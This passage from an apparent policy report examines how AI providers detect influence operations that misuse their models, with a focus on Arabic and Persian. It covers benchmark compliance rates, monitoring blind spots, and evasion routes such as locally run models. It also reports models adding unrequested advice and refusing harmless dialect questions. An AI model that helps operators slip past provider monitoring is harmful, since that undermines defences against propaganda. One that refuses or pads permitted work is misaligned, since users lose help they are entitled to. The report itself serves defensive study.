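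- OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes Chinese operators who used ChatGPT to extract usernames, add links to X or YouTube and format the results for worksheets. A provider could pass such a list directly to the platforms.

Work reports also contain boasts, so investigators have to check the claims. The Russian operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, and the staff of Bogus Bylines counted other people's views as their own success. In the Takaichi case, the status report named a hashtag, and OpenAI then found a small number of posts using it on X, Pixiv and Blogspot. The YouTube videos it found had single-digit views. The operators themselves reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of their accounts within days.

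In Arabic and Persian, work reports may be easier to monitor than posts. An official in Abu Dhabi or a contractor in Tehran would probably write to a superior in formal language, which models handle better than dialect. Like the Russian reports, the Emirati campaign's instruction file was valuable evidence because it stated the purpose of the work. A user who asks only for a joke in Gulf dialect gives a provider much less evidence of misuse.

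### InfoOps Bench

*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) measures how readily models write posts that promote state-backed claims. Its claims come from the researchers' monitoring system, which collects about a million articles and posts a week from media outlets, officials and other sources linked to Russia, China and Iran. Software extracts claims that would be harmful if people believed them and removes duplicates. An AI model scores each claim's potential harm from 1 to 10, and another checks it against mainstream news and fact-checking sites. Each week the benchmark adds 50 high-harm claims. The benchmark's scores exclude any that the fact-check rated true.

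Quelle and colleagues tested each claim on 17 models with four types of prompt, from a bare request for a social media post to one with an elaborate cover story. None of the prompts mentioned propaganda or the claim's source. A separate model then classified each response by whether it kept the claim, made it more harmful, toned it down or left it out. Its classifications matched those of human judges on the main result 92.3 per cent of the time.

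A model's integrity score is the share of responses in which it neither repeated the claim at full strength nor made it worse. Scores ranged from 9.3 per cent for Ministral 14B to 91.0 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5. Model size did not explain the differences. Models complied most with the bare request, so an operator may not need special skill to get help.

A model can score high simply because it avoids politics. To test for this, Quelle and colleagues asked the models for posts about 50 uncontroversial facts, such as Finland and Sweden joining NATO, and 50 well-supported claims critical of China. The table shows how often some of the models complied.

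| Model | State-backed claims | Uncontroversial facts | Claims critical of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9% | 70% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 72% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13% | 70% | 83% |
| Kimi K3 | 25% | 88% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 95% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 63% | 98% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67% | 96% | 18% |
| Ministral 14B | 91% | 96% | 98% |

Haiku's score is partly due to general caution. It often added unrequested advice about journalism to posts about plain facts, and the judge counted this as toning them down. Still, its compliance was 61 percentage points lower for state-backed claims than for uncontroversial facts, so it clearly distinguished between them. Ministral 14B hardly did so, with a gap of 5 points.

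Kimi K3 matched Haiku on these two measures, but it also avoided criticism of China. Its provider, Moonshot, blocked 55 of the 200 requests about China before the model could answer. No similar test used claims critical of Iran or the Gulf governments, so a model's reluctance to discuss those subjects could look like resistance to propaganda.

A model can also limit the damage without refusing, by toning down the claim. A toned-down post may be of little use to an operator who wants the claim repeated exactly. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a post every time, but it toned down the claim in 35 per cent of its responses and never made it more harmful. The Ministral models added invented details or otherwise made claims more harmful in 62 to 67 per cent of their responses.

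The benchmark's prompts and claims are all in English. Quelle and colleagues think it probably understates compliance in other languages, because earlier research found weaker safety features outside English, particularly in low-resource languages. That is a reasonable expectation for Persian and Arabic dialects, but they did not measure it. They also did not test Storm-2035's usual method, prompting in Persian for English text.

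Adding Persian would not be difficult. A researcher could ask for posts in English and in Persian, giving the instructions for each once in English and once in Persian. With 50 claims and four kinds of request, these four language combinations would produce 800 responses per model. Complying more often when instructed in Persian would be a different weakness from complying more often when writing in Persian, and the provider would need different training data to fix each.

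The scores also measure only how readily the model complies, not whether the provider would catch the operator. Even if the model writes a post, a provider that monitors conversations can still ban the account that asked for it.

### Safety tests in Arabic and Persian

Most published safety results for Arabic and Persian do not measure the detection of influence operations. OpenAI offers developers a free moderation tool that checks text for hate, violence and several other kinds of harmful content. When it released a new version in September 2024, it reported better results in 98 per cent of the 40 languages it had tested. It named ten languages, including English but not Arabic or Persian, in which the new version performed better than the old version had in English.

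The tool has no category for deceptive political campaigns, so even a perfect score in Persian would be little help against most influence networks.

OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, have also included a knowledge test made up of exam questions in 14 languages, including Arabic but not Persian. A model needs to understand a language to recognise a suspicious request in it, but it can understand the request and still agree to it. A test of refusals in Arabic would cover only the model's response, not the classifiers and investigators that also watch for misuse.

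The most direct evidence on Arabic dialect is that Claude Fable 5 refused to answer some harmless questions about Iraqi words. If a provider's monitoring makes similar mistakes, investigators will have to clear more false alarms about Iraqi users and may take longer to reach the people running real influence networks.

GPT-6 Astra's strong results on Iraqi vocabulary suggest that providers could now build better Arabic monitoring than they could two years ago. But checking every conversation with the best model would be expensive, and a provider that uses a smaller model for the first check may lose much of this improvement. None of these tests measures how well a provider detects covert political work in Persian.

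### How OpenAI found the networks

OpenAI seldom explains what started an investigation. The table covers 13 of its influence cases: two from 2024, seven from 2025 and four from February 2026.

| How the investigation began | Number | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Lead from Meta | 2 | Uncle Spam, No Bell |
| Research published by Microsoft | 1 | Storm-2035 in 2024 |
| Not stated, but the operators were already known to OpenAI | 2 | Storm-2035 in 2025, Stop News |
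| Not stated | 8 | A2Z, Sneer Review, High Five, VAGue Focus, Helgoland Bite, Trolling Stone, Fish Food, China's "cyber special operations" |

OpenAI may have found most of the eight unexplained cases itself, but the reports may have left out tips. ScopeCreep is a clearer success for automatic detection, but it was malware. Malicious code may be easier to recognise than a political comment because its technical function stays the same whether the developer writes in Russian or Persian.

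The Persian cases are mostly evidence that OpenAI can recognise operators whom others have already exposed. In the time between the two Storm-2035 cases in the table, it also banned accounts that wrote for outlets analysts had already linked to Storm-2035 or the IUVM. Bogus Bylines may be an exception, since neither Antoniuk nor Iran Journal mentions a tip. However, the invented journalist Michael Harrison had already appeared in Meta's March takedown, so Meta may have supplied a lead.

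The gap is even larger for Arabic. OpenAI does not describe anyone prompting in Arabic in any of the 13 cases. Arabic-speaking operators may prefer other models or write their prompts in English, as the Pakistani user in the Argentine campaign did. OpenAI may also be failing to detect them.

### Estimating how many networks escape

Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI had exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years. That count alone doesn't show OpenAI's recall, the share of operations using its models that it exposed. Recall would be 91 per cent if there had been 33 such operations, but 10 per cent if there had been 300. An increase in bans wouldn't show that recall had improved either, because the number of operations may have grown faster.

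Biologists estimate fish populations by catching some fish, marking and releasing them, then making a second catch and seeing how many are marked. This method, called capture-recapture, could also estimate the number of influence networks if a platform and a model provider searched for them independently.

Suppose $N$ networks use a certain model. The platform finds $n_1$ of them, the provider finds $n_2$, and $m$ are on both lists. If the searches are independent, the platform should have found the same share of the provider's networks as of all networks:

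$$\frac{m}{n_2} = \frac{n_1}{N}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

In an invented example, the platform finds 40 networks and the provider finds 30, including 12 that both find. The estimated total is 100 networks. Together the two companies have found 58, so an estimated 42 remain undetected. The provider's estimated recall is 30 per cent.

Shared leads break the assumption of independence. Suppose the platform tells the provider about 14 networks that the provider had missed, and the provider confirms them all. The provider's total rises to 44 and the overlap to 26, so the estimate falls to 68, which would leave only 10 networks undetected. There are still 100 networks, and 42 of them are undetected.

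Networks that both companies can easily find have the same effect. In the next table, each company finds 80 per cent of English-language networks but only 10 per cent of Persian-language ones.

| Invented example | Platform finds | Provider finds | Both find | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent searches | 40 | 30 | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| The same, with 14 shared leads | 40 | 44 | 26 | 68 | 100 |
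| English networks | 80 | 80 | 64 | 100 | 100 |
| Persian networks | 10 | 10 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| English and Persian combined | 90 | 90 | 65 | 125 | 200 |

Estimating each language separately fixes this problem but leaves too few cases per language. If OpenAI and Meta happened to have two Persian networks in common instead of one, the estimate would drop from 100 to 50. With no overlap, the formula would give no answer. A useful estimate for Persian would need many more cases than the two companies have disclosed.

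The estimate can also be too high. If the platform looks mainly for networks of fake personas and the provider mainly for automated comment writing, their lists will overlap less than chance would predict. But companies that exchange leads and are weak in the same languages are more likely to underestimate the total. The companies also have to agree on what counts as one network.

### Operators who switch models

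A ban can interrupt an operation that depends heavily on one provider. *Operation "A2Z"* (OpenAI, 2024) describes a network that used OpenAI's models to create biographies, analyse posts and draft replies in many languages. OpenAI identified around 150 matching accounts on X and Facebook. Many praised Azerbaijan, and one cluster promoted the UAE as a stable place to invest. After OpenAI cut off access in early June 2024, the accounts it had identified stopped posting and stayed inactive throughout that summer's elections in the EU, Britain and France.

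Some resumed posting in late August, and a few of their new posts appeared to be AI-generated, but not by OpenAI's models. OpenAI's ban stopped the posts for weeks but did not shut down the operator. OpenAI also linked the same operator to the commercial persona service that Anthropic exposed in 2025. Anthropic's detailed report made that link possible, which is a good reason for providers to publish more than the number of accounts they ban.

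Other operators have been just as persistent. OpenAI says the Philippine marketing firm behind High Five tried several times to return after its first ban. Stop News, a Russian operation that OpenAI exposed in 2024, came back in 2025 and used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video generators. It made far fewer images with OpenAI's models than before. VIGINUM, the French government agency that detects foreign interference, also found that the operation was using far fewer AI images since Meta and OpenAI had reported on it. Public exposure may have made the operators more careful.

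Misuse of open-weight models is harder to detect because an operator who runs one on their own computers sends no prompts to a provider. The Chinese user who asked for help with the Takaichi campaign described an operation with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. None of the posts OpenAI found appeared to come from its own models. OpenAI learned about the operation because one participant used ChatGPT to edit the reports, and it might have seen nothing if that person had used Qwen instead.

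An Iranian or Gulf operator can also run its own model, and the cost of doing so is falling. The Ministral models, which did worst in *InfoOps Bench*, are small enough to run on modest hardware. A small model may write poor Iraqi or Gulf dialect, but that matters less to an operator who wants formal Arabic articles or English comments. Capture-recapture can't solve this problem either, because a network that runs its own model and posts only on Telegram would be on neither OpenAI's list nor Meta's.

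### What would settle the argument

Model providers can detect misuse in languages other than English. OpenAI has banned operators who prompted in Persian, Russian and Chinese and who wrote in English, Spanish, German, French, Turkish and Urdu, among other languages. One Chinese network generated 220 English and Urdu comments about Mahrang Baloch, an activist from Balochistan, for a TikTok video that showed 199 comments in total. OpenAI caught the network while it was still small.

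These cases don't show that monitoring works equally well in every language, and the critics' strongest objection is that providers publish nothing that would allow a comparison. The repeated bans of Storm-2035 are probably evidence both of good detection and of a failure to keep the operators away. Providers have at least a record of catching known groups in Persian, but for Arabic, OpenAI's cases provide almost no evidence and Anthropic's Emirati case is only one success.

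A planted test would provide the missing recall figure. An outside organisation could hire Persian, Arabic and English speakers to imitate influence operators on a provider's service, without posting the output anywhere. The provider's investigators would not know which accounts were part of the test. If they caught 32 of 40 English operations and 20 of 40 Persian ones, recall would be 80 per cent in English and 50 per cent in Persian. That gap is about three times its standard error, so it would be unlikely to arise by chance. The test could also include formal Arabic and several dialects, and measure how long each detection took.

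The false positive rate requires a separate check. Reviewers who know the language could examine a random sample of banned or restricted accounts, including those whose owners never appealed. They should also sample ordinary Persian and Arabic users to measure how often the system wrongly flags them, which can't be calculated from bans alone.

For real cases, providers could publish the operator's language, the output language, the dates of the first suspicious prompt and of detection, and whether the investigation began with a tip. Meta and OpenAI could also give an independent auditor their full lists, with shared leads marked, so the auditor could estimate the overlap without disclosing prompts or login records. If they did this for several years, there might be enough Persian and Arabic cases to compare with the English ones.
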